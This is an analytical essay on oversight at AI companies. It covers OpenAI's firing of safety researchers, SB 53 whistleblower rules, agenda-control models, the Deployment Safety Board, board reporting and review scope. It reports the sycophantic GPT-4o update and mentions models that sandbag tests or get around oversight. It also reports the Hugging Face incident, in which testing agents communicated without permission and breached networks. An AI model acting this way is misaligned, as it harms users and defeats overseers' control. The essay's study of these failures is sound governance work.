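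The day before, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, as a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking information to a news site about model designs that would be harder to monitor.

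Each of them disputed a different accusation. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company told her it was for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting work, had asked IT to remove it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

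Later reports added possible reasons for the firings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) described a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

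The letter also says that staff could disagree openly until the week of the firings, and that communications about the dismissals had since made the colleagues who stayed afraid to speak. Korbak and colleagues argued that employees were "left guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now end a career. Employees who do not know what will be punished will usually avoid anything that might be.

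Proving why OpenAI fired the three would not show whether it had silenced anyone else. Even if the company acted only to protect confidential information, colleagues who think it punished safety work may go quiet, or they may speak up more loudly in response.

The evidence that staff kept silent is weak. The three researchers knew their colleagues well, but they had left the company and had an interest in showing that their dismissal did harm. They also mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, so many staff had recently been willing to take a public position. However, those employees signed before the dismissals, and signing a petition with hundreds of others is safer than objecting alone. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. That had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI described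 its pilot with METR and three other outside organisations.

Employees also learn from what happens to earlier warnings. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter asking, among other things, whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin reports that the letter cites a New York Times account of two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If the account is accurate, this was closer to a bad decision than a non-decision, because the executives gave an answer and a reason. But anyone who heard about the exchange would have less reason to expect the next warning to work.

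### What few complaints can mean

Ali and colleagues interviewed Siva, a director at a large technology company who did not work on ethics. He had never consulted the company's fairness team. He said the company was "well-managed", so ethical problems "rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised the same company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

A workplace with few complaints may have few problems, as Siva thought. Alternatively, staff may sort out problems in conversation before anyone files a complaint, or they may be afraid to complain or have given up. Other evidence should differ between these three cases.

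| Evidence | Few problems | Good informal channels | Fear or futility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Staff know of few unresolved concerns | Staff had concerns and got answers | Staff have concerns that they told nobody about |
| Formal reporting channel | Little use, and staff trust it | Little use, but changes follow from conversations | Little use, or mostly anonymous reports |
| Exit interviews | Little that is new | Concerns that managers already knew about | Serious concerns that managers had never heard |
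| Review after an accident | Nobody had foreseen it | Messages show that staff discussed the risk | Staff say they saw it coming and kept quiet |

An anonymous survey is probably the most useful of these, because the company can ask staff who have stayed whether they have held back a concern. The company would need to repeat the survey to have results to compare. Surveys at OpenAI before and after October 2026, for example, could have tested the researchers' claim. Anonymity is harder to protect in small teams, because an answer about one model's cyber tests might identify the only person who ran them.

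Exit interviews come too late for many decisions, and departing employees may still hold back concerns because they want a good reference. Reviews after an accident suffer from hindsight, so a note dated before the accident is much better evidence than a memory. No single source is reliable enough, but a company that found unreported concerns in both its surveys and its exit interviews would have little reason to keep treating a lack of complaints as reassuring.

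California's Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. A low total could mean either that employees had few concerns or that they did not report them, and a rise might mean only that more employees had heard of the law.

### What California's SB 53 protects

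The summaries are part of SB 53, a September 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* forbids them to retaliate against a "covered employee" who makes a protected report, or to use a contract or policy to prevent such a report.

SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this definition unclear. It might include everyone who works on information security, or only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. An employee who is unsure has to judge whether the law covers them before raising a concern.

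In California, covered employees can now report a danger even if the company has broken no law. They need reasonable cause to believe that a "catastrophic risk" poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. This means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count under the second of these categories, however large it is.

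Other employees have a narrower right to report violations of the law, including SB 53 itself. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that the new section leaves this older protection intact. An engineer outside the safety team could report that a large developer had lied about catastrophic risks or ignored its own published safety framework. But OpenAI's framework calls for a holistic judgment, so an engineer who thinks the company judged badly may be unable to identify a violation.

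Contractors and outside evaluators have neither protection, although companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Early drafts of the bill covered contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

The protection also depends on whom the employee tells. A covered employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not included, so the protection probably would not cover a dispute like Korbak's, over what an employee told METR.

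An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the company. The Institute for Law & AI expects damages to be available, but Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts more litigation over remedies. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

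Companies of that size must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Employees need only good faith to use it, but they need "reasonable cause", a stricter standard, to be protected against retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but weakly supported worry could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section.

Besides reducing the risk of speaking, the channel gives a concern a better chance of reaching someone who can act on it, because the company must update the employee every month and report to the board every quarter on the disclosures and its responses. But a quarter is a long time in a release schedule, and a director who reads about a concern may still have to get it onto the board's agenda.

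## Agenda control: which questions reach the body, and what happens if it is silent

Agenda control is power over which questions go to a body, in what form and when. The person who prepares a board's agenda has this power, and can use it to keep a concern from the directors even if no employee is afraid to speak.

Economists and political scientists have modelled agenda control more precisely than most of Bachrach and Baratz's ideas. Their models predict an outcome from what each side wants, who makes the proposal, who can keep a matter from reaching the body, and what happens if the body does nothing.

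### Proposals, gates and defaults

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out the basic model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). An official who wants a large budget proposes a level of spending, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level that the law sets in advance. Suppose voters want to spend $10 million on schools, and a rejection would leave only $4 million. If they dislike overspending and underspending equally, they will accept anything up to $16 million, because $16 million is no further from $10 million than $4 million is. If a rejection would leave $9 million, the official can get only $11 million.

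The official in this model has proposal power, the ability to choose the option that others vote on. The level that applies after a rejection is the default outcome, which is what happens if the body does nothing. The more the voters dislike the default, the more the official can get them to accept.

Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay modeled gatekeeping, the power to keep a question from reaching a body at all, in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983). In their model, a legislative committee decides whether to send a bill to the full chamber, which may then be free to amend it. A committee that looks ahead will hold the bill back if it prefers the existing law to the version the chamber would pass. The chamber then never votes on the bill, so its voting record doesn't show the dispute.

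Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins applied similar reasoning to the US House of Representatives in *Setting the Agenda* (2005). They distinguished positive agenda control, the power to bring a proposal to a vote, from negative agenda control, the power to keep one from a vote. The majority party holds the posts that can block a bill. Cox and McCubbins counted how often a bill passed even though most members of a party voted against it, and found that this seldom happened to the majority party. They concluded that its leaders were blocking bills that would split it. Keith Krehbiel later objected that a similar pattern could appear in a legislature where parties had no control over the agenda.

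In an AI company, managers often have negative agenda control over a staff committee, because they decide whether a model needs review and when it is ready. If a committee has approved every model it reviewed, that may be because managers sent it only the models they expected it to approve.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can choose any level of safeguards from 0 (releasing a model as it is) to 10 (holding it back). Management wants 2 and the reviewer wants 7. Each side judges an outcome only by its distance from the number it wants, and each knows what the other wants. The reviewer's ruling binds the company.

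First, let management make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, with a default of 0:

1. If the reviewer rejects the offer, the outcome is 0, which is 7 points from what the reviewer wants.
2. The reviewer will therefore accept any offer within 7 points of 7, which covers the whole scale.
3. Management offers 2, exactly what it wants. The reviewer accepts, because 2 is only 5 points away.

Now change the default to 10, so that the company holds the model unless the reviewer agrees to release it:

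1. If the reviewer rejects the offer, the outcome is 10, which is 3 points from what the reviewer wants.
2. The reviewer will therefore accept only offers between 4 and 10.
3. Management offers 4, the acceptable level closest to 2. The reviewer is indifferent between 4 and 10, and the model assumes that an indifferent reviewer accepts. Otherwise management would offer slightly more than 4.

In general, if the default is *d*, the reviewer accepts an offer *x* whenever |*x* − 7| ≤ |*d* − 7|, and management picks the acceptable *x* closest to 2.

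| Default | Offers the reviewer accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 to 9 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 only | 7 |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 to 10 | 4 |

A reviewer would do better under a default that applied a demanding standard set of safeguards until the two sides agreed on something else than under the strictest default, a complete hold. A complete hold goes further than the reviewer wants, so management can get weak safeguards accepted by offering them as the only alternative. A reviewer who can only approve or block a release may be in this position.

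The result changes if the default is 0 and the reviewer may amend a proposal freely:

1. If management refers the matter, the reviewer sets the safeguards at 7, which is 5 points from what management wants.
2. If management never refers it, the outcome is 0, which is only 2 points from what management wants.
3. Management keeps the matter to itself, and the outcome is 0.

Both sides would have preferred 2. Management would have got exactly what it wanted, and the reviewer would have been 5 points from the level it wanted instead of 7. They cannot reach 2 because the reviewer would want to raise the level to 7 once it had the matter, and management would not believe a promise to stop at 2. The reviewer is therefore worse off with the right to amend than it would be if it could only vote yes or no.

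The reviewer could get the matter referred by credibly committing to ask for less than 4, because management prefers anything between 0 and 4 to the default of 0. Changing the rules would help the reviewer more. If the default were 10, management would refer the matter, because 7 is closer than 10 to what it wants. If the default stayed at 0 but the reviewer could take up the matter without a referral, the outcome would also be 7.

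A large enough penalty for skipping review can also work. Management gains 3 points by withholding the matter, since it ends up 2 points from its preferred level instead of 5. If there is a 50% chance that someone finds out, the penalty must exceed 6 points to deter management.

Skipping a review does not prove that management expected a strict ruling. Suppose the reviewer also wanted 2. Management would still skip the review if it expected to lose more than 2 points from the delay. Management may therefore bypass a slow committee even when everyone agrees about safety.

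Real safeguards differ in kind as well as strictness, and managers often have to guess what a committee will do. The example also assumes that the committee's ruling is binding, and many companies do not accept binding rulings. In 2022, for example, Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced a drone for schools despite its ethics board's objections.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The best-documented disputes over access to a review body concern the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran together. In October 2023, Microsoft told the British government that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product (Microsoft, 2023). The companies' own teams prepared the documents for the board. Microsoft also ran a separate safety review of each product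 afterwards.

On paper, a model above the threshold had to wait for the board, so it would be held if the board did not act. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested something similar in an October 2015 email to Elon Musk about a safety board that would be the "second key" for releases. Such a board protects against a hasty release only if nobody can release a model without its approval.

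In 2022, Microsoft tested OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Members of Congress raised the test in an August 2024 letter to Altman (U.S. Senate, 2024). They noted that Microsoft had at first denied the test, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee's account and questions from the press.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, gave evidence about the test in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accuses the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), Campbell did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent because companies would need reliable procedures as their models became more powerful.

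The India test shows that a rule requiring the board's approval does not by itself ensure that a model is held until the board approves it. Microsoft could run the model in its own search engine without the board's agreement, so in practice the default was release. In 2023 Microsoft told the British government that the board's reviews had included GPT-4. This is consistent with the India test, because a board can review a model that is already in use, but a reader of the statement would not have guessed that the test came before the review.

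These accounts do not establish why the test went ahead. Someone may have expected the board to demand changes, wanted to avoid a delay, or thought a limited test did not count as a deployment. The accounts also do not identify anyone who objected beforehand, so the case does not meet the first of the four conditions for a non-decision and was instead a failure to follow the procedure that would have produced a decision.

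OpenAI's directors also lacked accurate information about the safety board's rulings. In winter 2022, Altman told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book, which relied on insiders. Altman had also not told the directors about the test in India.

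A director who has been told nothing about a feature may still ask what is coming next, but one who has been falsely told that the safety board approved it has a good reason to move on. The effect is the same whether the false report was a lie or a mistake. Directors can guard against both by getting rulings directly from the review body.

The third dispute concerned whether a model needed review at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified in a recorded deposition that the jury saw in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

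Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and testified that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board. This was therefore not a non-decision, but the question reached the board because a senior executive doubted what she had heard and knew whom to ask. A less senior employee might have accepted that the lawyers had settled the matter, particularly since checking would have meant questioning the chief executive's word.

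### How good the evidence is

Several witnesses described the dispute over the legal department's advice, but their accounts are not independent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, included the dispute in a 52-page memo to the independent directors in 2023. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (2025), he confirmed that all the screenshots in that section of the memo came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the dispute.

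OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, and he did not know. She also asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Sutskever replied that he had thought he knew at the time, but only secondhand, and that "secondhand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation".

Sutskever's memo is therefore weak evidence of what Altman said. Murati's testimony is much better, because she took part in the conversation and answered under oath. Her account of Kwon's position is still secondhand, and Kwon or a dated legal note could confirm or contradict it. Murati was also critical of Altman's management and later founded a competing company, although she testified that the directors had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" by dismissing him.

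*Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a report on the trial, says the disputed legal advice concerned GPT-4 Turbo's launch in India, which appears to combine two separate events. The India test involved an early version of GPT-4 in 2022. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's testimony contradicts that part of his argument.

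OpenAI argued more broadly that Musk had sued mainly to damage a competitor to his own AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Both points may be correct, but neither shows whether the board saw a particular model before its release.

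Microsoft's lawyers mostly tried to distance the company from the events. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, wrote that they kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been there. That may be a fair answer to questions about Altman's conversations with Murati, but not to questions about the India test, which Microsoft ran itself.

In 2024, the members of Congress asked OpenAI for information that would show how well the procedure worked. They wanted to know the board's capability threshold, every time a product had bypassed safety procedures, and the circumstances in which one might do so. They also asked for a flowchart of who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. These questions would be useful to ask any developer.

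### What OpenAI's directors did not hear

Until November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, but it did not routinely approve products. If the directors took no action, a product went ahead. They could influence a launch only if they heard about it in time.

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She said the board was used to "not being very informed". Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that, by her account, management routinely left directors uninformed about major developments. She also testified about the quality of the safety reviews, which in Lopatto's account had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

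The directors might not have objected to ChatGPT. OpenAI had already made similar models available to developers, and few people inside or outside the company expected ChatGPT to become so popular. Management could reasonably have considered it a minor launch. But in that case management made that judgment for the directors, who could not challenge it without knowing about the launch.

Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

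In 2023, after Sutskever raised concerns about Altman with the independent directors, one or more of them asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He testified that he sent the resulting memo only to the independent directors because he expected that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever had also waited for the board's membership to change. He testified that for at least a year he had considered proposing Altman's removal, but had not thought it feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". This is a clear example of an anticipated reaction, and it shows how much the timing of an unchanged question can matter.

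Because the directors went around the chief executive, they depended on other informants. Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever had suggested that the directors speak to several other people, but he did not know whether anyone had done so, and he could not recall discussing it with them. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A board that calls in a matter still needs to hear from more than one source, because a single source can control what the board learns just as a chief executive can.

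The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. When OpenAI announced the results in March 2024, it said that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and was not due to concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI's account contradicts the claim that the directors had found a dangerous product, but it does not establish whether they had been getting the information they needed to look for one.

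David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert witness for Musk's side, told the jury that a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who withholds such information. He based his opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume, so his testimony is evidence about good practice, not about what Altman did.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Automation can keep questions from human reviewers even when no executive is hiding anything. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new features and changes on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. These were product reviews, separate from any decision to release an AI model.

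Previously, human risk assessors had to approve a change before a team could launch it. Under the new arrangement, the team would fill in a questionnaire about the project and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would identify the risks and list requirements. The team would then check for itself that it had met the requirements. People could still review a project that involved new risks or on which the team wanted advice, but the product team would decide whether they did.

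Meta had moved the default for most projects towards release and had let the people who wanted to launch control which projects reached reviewers. A team that described its project inaccurately, even by mistake, could get the wrong decision without any reviewer noticing.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited those decisions, and that it still used human expertise for new and complex issues. But NPR reported that the documents showed Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts can be true if a sensitive area contains many trivial changes. It is hard to tell which changes are trivial, however, and a questionnaire may miss a risk that its designers did not think of.

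### Who sorts the cases

Every large company has to sort its cases. If a committee had to examine each change to a product used by billions of people, it would either delay harmless improvements for months or approve them without reading them. A crowded agenda can also hide a serious matter among trivial ones. Meta's decision to automate some reviews, like Microsoft and OpenAI's use of a capability threshold, therefore does not prove a wish to avoid scrutiny.

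But sorting is a judgment about risk, so it matters who does it. A team with a launch date has a reason to see its project as routine, even if its members are honest. Sorting is more reliable when it is done by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch, or when it follows a rule that leaves little room for interpretation. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described mandatory impact assessments, which come close to such a rule.

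Any sorting rule will miss some cases, so the body also needs the power to call in a case that nobody referred. This power places little burden on the company when the sorting works, because the body will seldom use it. It also gives managers a reason to refer borderline cases, since withholding one no longer guarantees that the body won't review it.

| Arrangement | Who sorts the cases | Whether the body can call one in |
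|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board, as Microsoft described it in 2023 | The two companies, using agreed thresholds | Microsoft described no such power |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board before November 2023 | Management | Yes, if the directors learned of the matter |
| Meta's product reviews, as NPR described them in 2025 | Software, using the product team's answers | The product team decides whether to ask for human review; Meta audits some decisions |
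| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2026 | Management, under the company's framework | It can review a release decision and require information |

OpenAI's current committee has a stronger position on paper than the Deployment Safety Board had in Microsoft's description. Its power to require information would have helped Toner in 2022, but she still would not have known that ChatGPT was about to launch. A committee needs a list of the cases that others decided not to send it, with a sentence or two on why each did not need review.

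The committee can check a random sample of the list instead of reading all of it closely. Suppose software approves 9,000 changes in a year and 1% of them, or 90, should have gone to a human reviewer. If the committee examines 200 changes at random, the chance that it finds none of the 90 is about 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If it examines 300, the chance falls to about 5%. With random samples alone, the committee would probably miss a single catastrophic mistake, so it would also want to examine some cases chosen because they looked unusual.

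The list of models that managers have judged exempt has to reach the committee before launch. If a company gave its committee five working days to call in any model on the list for review, the committee's silence would still lead to release, but only after someone outside the product team had a chance to object.

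## Scope limits: questions ruled outside the mandate

Here, a scope limit is a rule, or a reading of a rule, that places a question outside a body's mandate. Even a committee that can call in any model for review has such limits. An objection may arrive in time and every member may think it serious, but the committee can still reply that the matter belongs elsewhere.

A limit by subject excludes a kind of harm. For example, a committee on weapons and cyberattacks has no mandate to judge whether a chatbot flatters its users. A limit by stage restricts review to certain times, usually just before release, so the months of testing fall outside the committee's mandate. Limits can also come from interpretation, when the rules might cover a case but someone reads them as excluding it. Under that reading, the committee can truthfully say that it followed its rules.

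Each of these replies settles what the committee may consider but leaves the objection undecided. A committee without authority over a question does not meet the second condition for a non-decision, so it is not responsible for the outcome. But the chief executive and the board usually have that authority. If every committee turns a question away and no executive or director rules on it, the company as a whole can still make a non-decision.

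### Persuasion and the five criteria

Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed its models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, which might help someone swing an election or run a propaganda campaign. It dropped this category in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company explained that it would track capabilities whose risks met five criteria. OpenAI defines them in the framework roughly as follows:

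1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way in which advanced AI could lead to severe harm in this area.
2. Measurable: the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the framework's threshold for severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

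OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its five criteria, but did not go through them one by one. Persuasion does have trouble meeting some of them, because propaganda is old, its effects build up slowly, and the harm from a manipulated election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. But OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, and could have written them to include it had it wanted to keep the category, so they are not an independent reason for the removal.

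The requirement that a risk be measurable can exclude a danger because the science is immature, even though poor measurement is also a reason to worry. OpenAI partly addressed this by creating "Research Categories" for risks that do not yet qualify, such as nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform in tests. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of these risks and considers whether to recommend changes. Persuasion did not become a Research Category, so it is also left out of these reviews.

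OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and the company restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. It also investigates misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided over the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, argued that it ignored context because persuasion might be far more dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to rely on the terms of service.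 He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical attack.

The researcher's point is a good one for models that run on OpenAI's servers. An influence campaign involves accounts, audiences and repeated posts, and investigators may find it more easily in actual use than in a laboratory test. The point is much weaker for a downloadable model like gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI cannot see what people do with their copies.

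Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides on them, so someone at OpenAI can answer for the decision to remove persuasion. If an employee now objects that a new model is dangerously persuasive, the group can reply that the framework does not cover persuasion.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

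OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly frank account of the review. The company had combined several changes that each looked good separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, partly because users tend to favour agreeable answers.

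Before launch, the company ran automated tests, had experienced staff try the model, and gave it to a small number of users to compare with the old one. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

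OpenAI's rules gave these doubts little weight. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a release. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the process either.

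The company then considered whether to hold back the update solely because of the testers' subjective impressions. It decided to launch, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". By the Sunday after the rollout, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI considered the testers' doubts and rejected them for a stated reason, so this was a decision, and by the company's own account a bad one, rather than a non-decision. Nobody ruled on sycophancy specifically, but nobody had raised it in the testing. The scope limit affected the outcome less directly. Testers who found the model's personality unpleasant had only an impression to set against favourable numbers, because no test with the power to block the launch covered personality, as one did for help with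 cyberattacks.

The old persuasion category might well have missed the episode, since flattering a user is different from helping a propagandist, so it would be wrong to blame the category's removal. In both cases, OpenAI's formal review concentrated on severe, deliberate harm, whereas the update made an everyday product worse for ordinary users.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, but did not name the person or body that would give the approval. These published commitments widen the review, because the next tester with a similar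 doubt can cite them when asking for a ruling.

### Two frameworks and the time before release

Most safety reviews lead up to a model's release, since that is when the public first gets access to it. But staff use new models for months before release, and some models are never released. OpenAI's two frameworks treat this internal use differently.

The Preparedness Framework covers a system that only employees use if it is a significant agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) and is substantially more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI can also apply the framework at a point it chooses during development, if its forecasts suggest that a model may already pose a severe risk. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision.

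The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, is narrower on this point. It applies to released models and "in some cases" to models in internal use, with respect to the risk that a model gets around oversight. It does not define those cases.

| Question | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, for significant new agents and selected points in development | In some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight |
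| Does it cover manipulation? | No | Yes, but OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release |
| What happens at the highest level of danger? | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not release a model with unacceptable remaining risk; no specific rule on halting development |
| Who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold? | Safety Advisory Group | No body named; the group's recommendations inform the written justification |
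| Do outsiders test the model? | Yes, if OpenAI thinks it warranted and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |

Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. That description is fair on internal use and on halting development. The two documents differ less on outside testing than the campaigners suggest, because the older commitment also depends on OpenAI's judgment. In other respects the newer document is wider, with a lower threshold for harm and the return of manipulation as a covered risk. However, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has set no detailed risk tiers for it.

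OpenAI presents its Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework as complementary. It intends to keep the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. The difference between the two matters most if OpenAI breaks a commitment. According to Not For Private Gain, failing to follow the Frontier Governance Framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53. The fuller rules on internal use are in the Preparedness Framework.

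Anthropic has made a similar arrangement. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company published a separate, thinner Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher's article presents the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stronger rules. A company can have a sound reason for using two documents, since it may hesitate to make ambitious promises if every missed detail could bring a fine, but the regulator then enforces the thinner one.

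### Harm during testing: the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened before any release, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that two models were involved and that the main one was a research model used only inside OpenAI. A review triggered by a proposal to release that model would have come too late, and might never have taken place.

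Not For Private Gain's account of the preceding weeks, based largely on OpenAI's disclosures, describes several times when staff might have stopped the tests. Agents had begun communicating without permission in May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the fault and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

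The responders' advice on 27 June was a decision, and in hindsight a bad one. It is less clear whether anyone with wider authority considered the tests as a whole. The Preparedness Framework applies to deployments and to selected points in development, and an evaluation of a research model is not obviously either. Staff could reasonably have disagreed about whether it applied, and it is not clear whether anyone asked the Safety Advisory Group.

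To find out whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests. The company may therefore run the riskiest version of a model before anyone has ruled on how dangerous it is. The framework calls for safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level, but this helps only if the forecast comes early enough.

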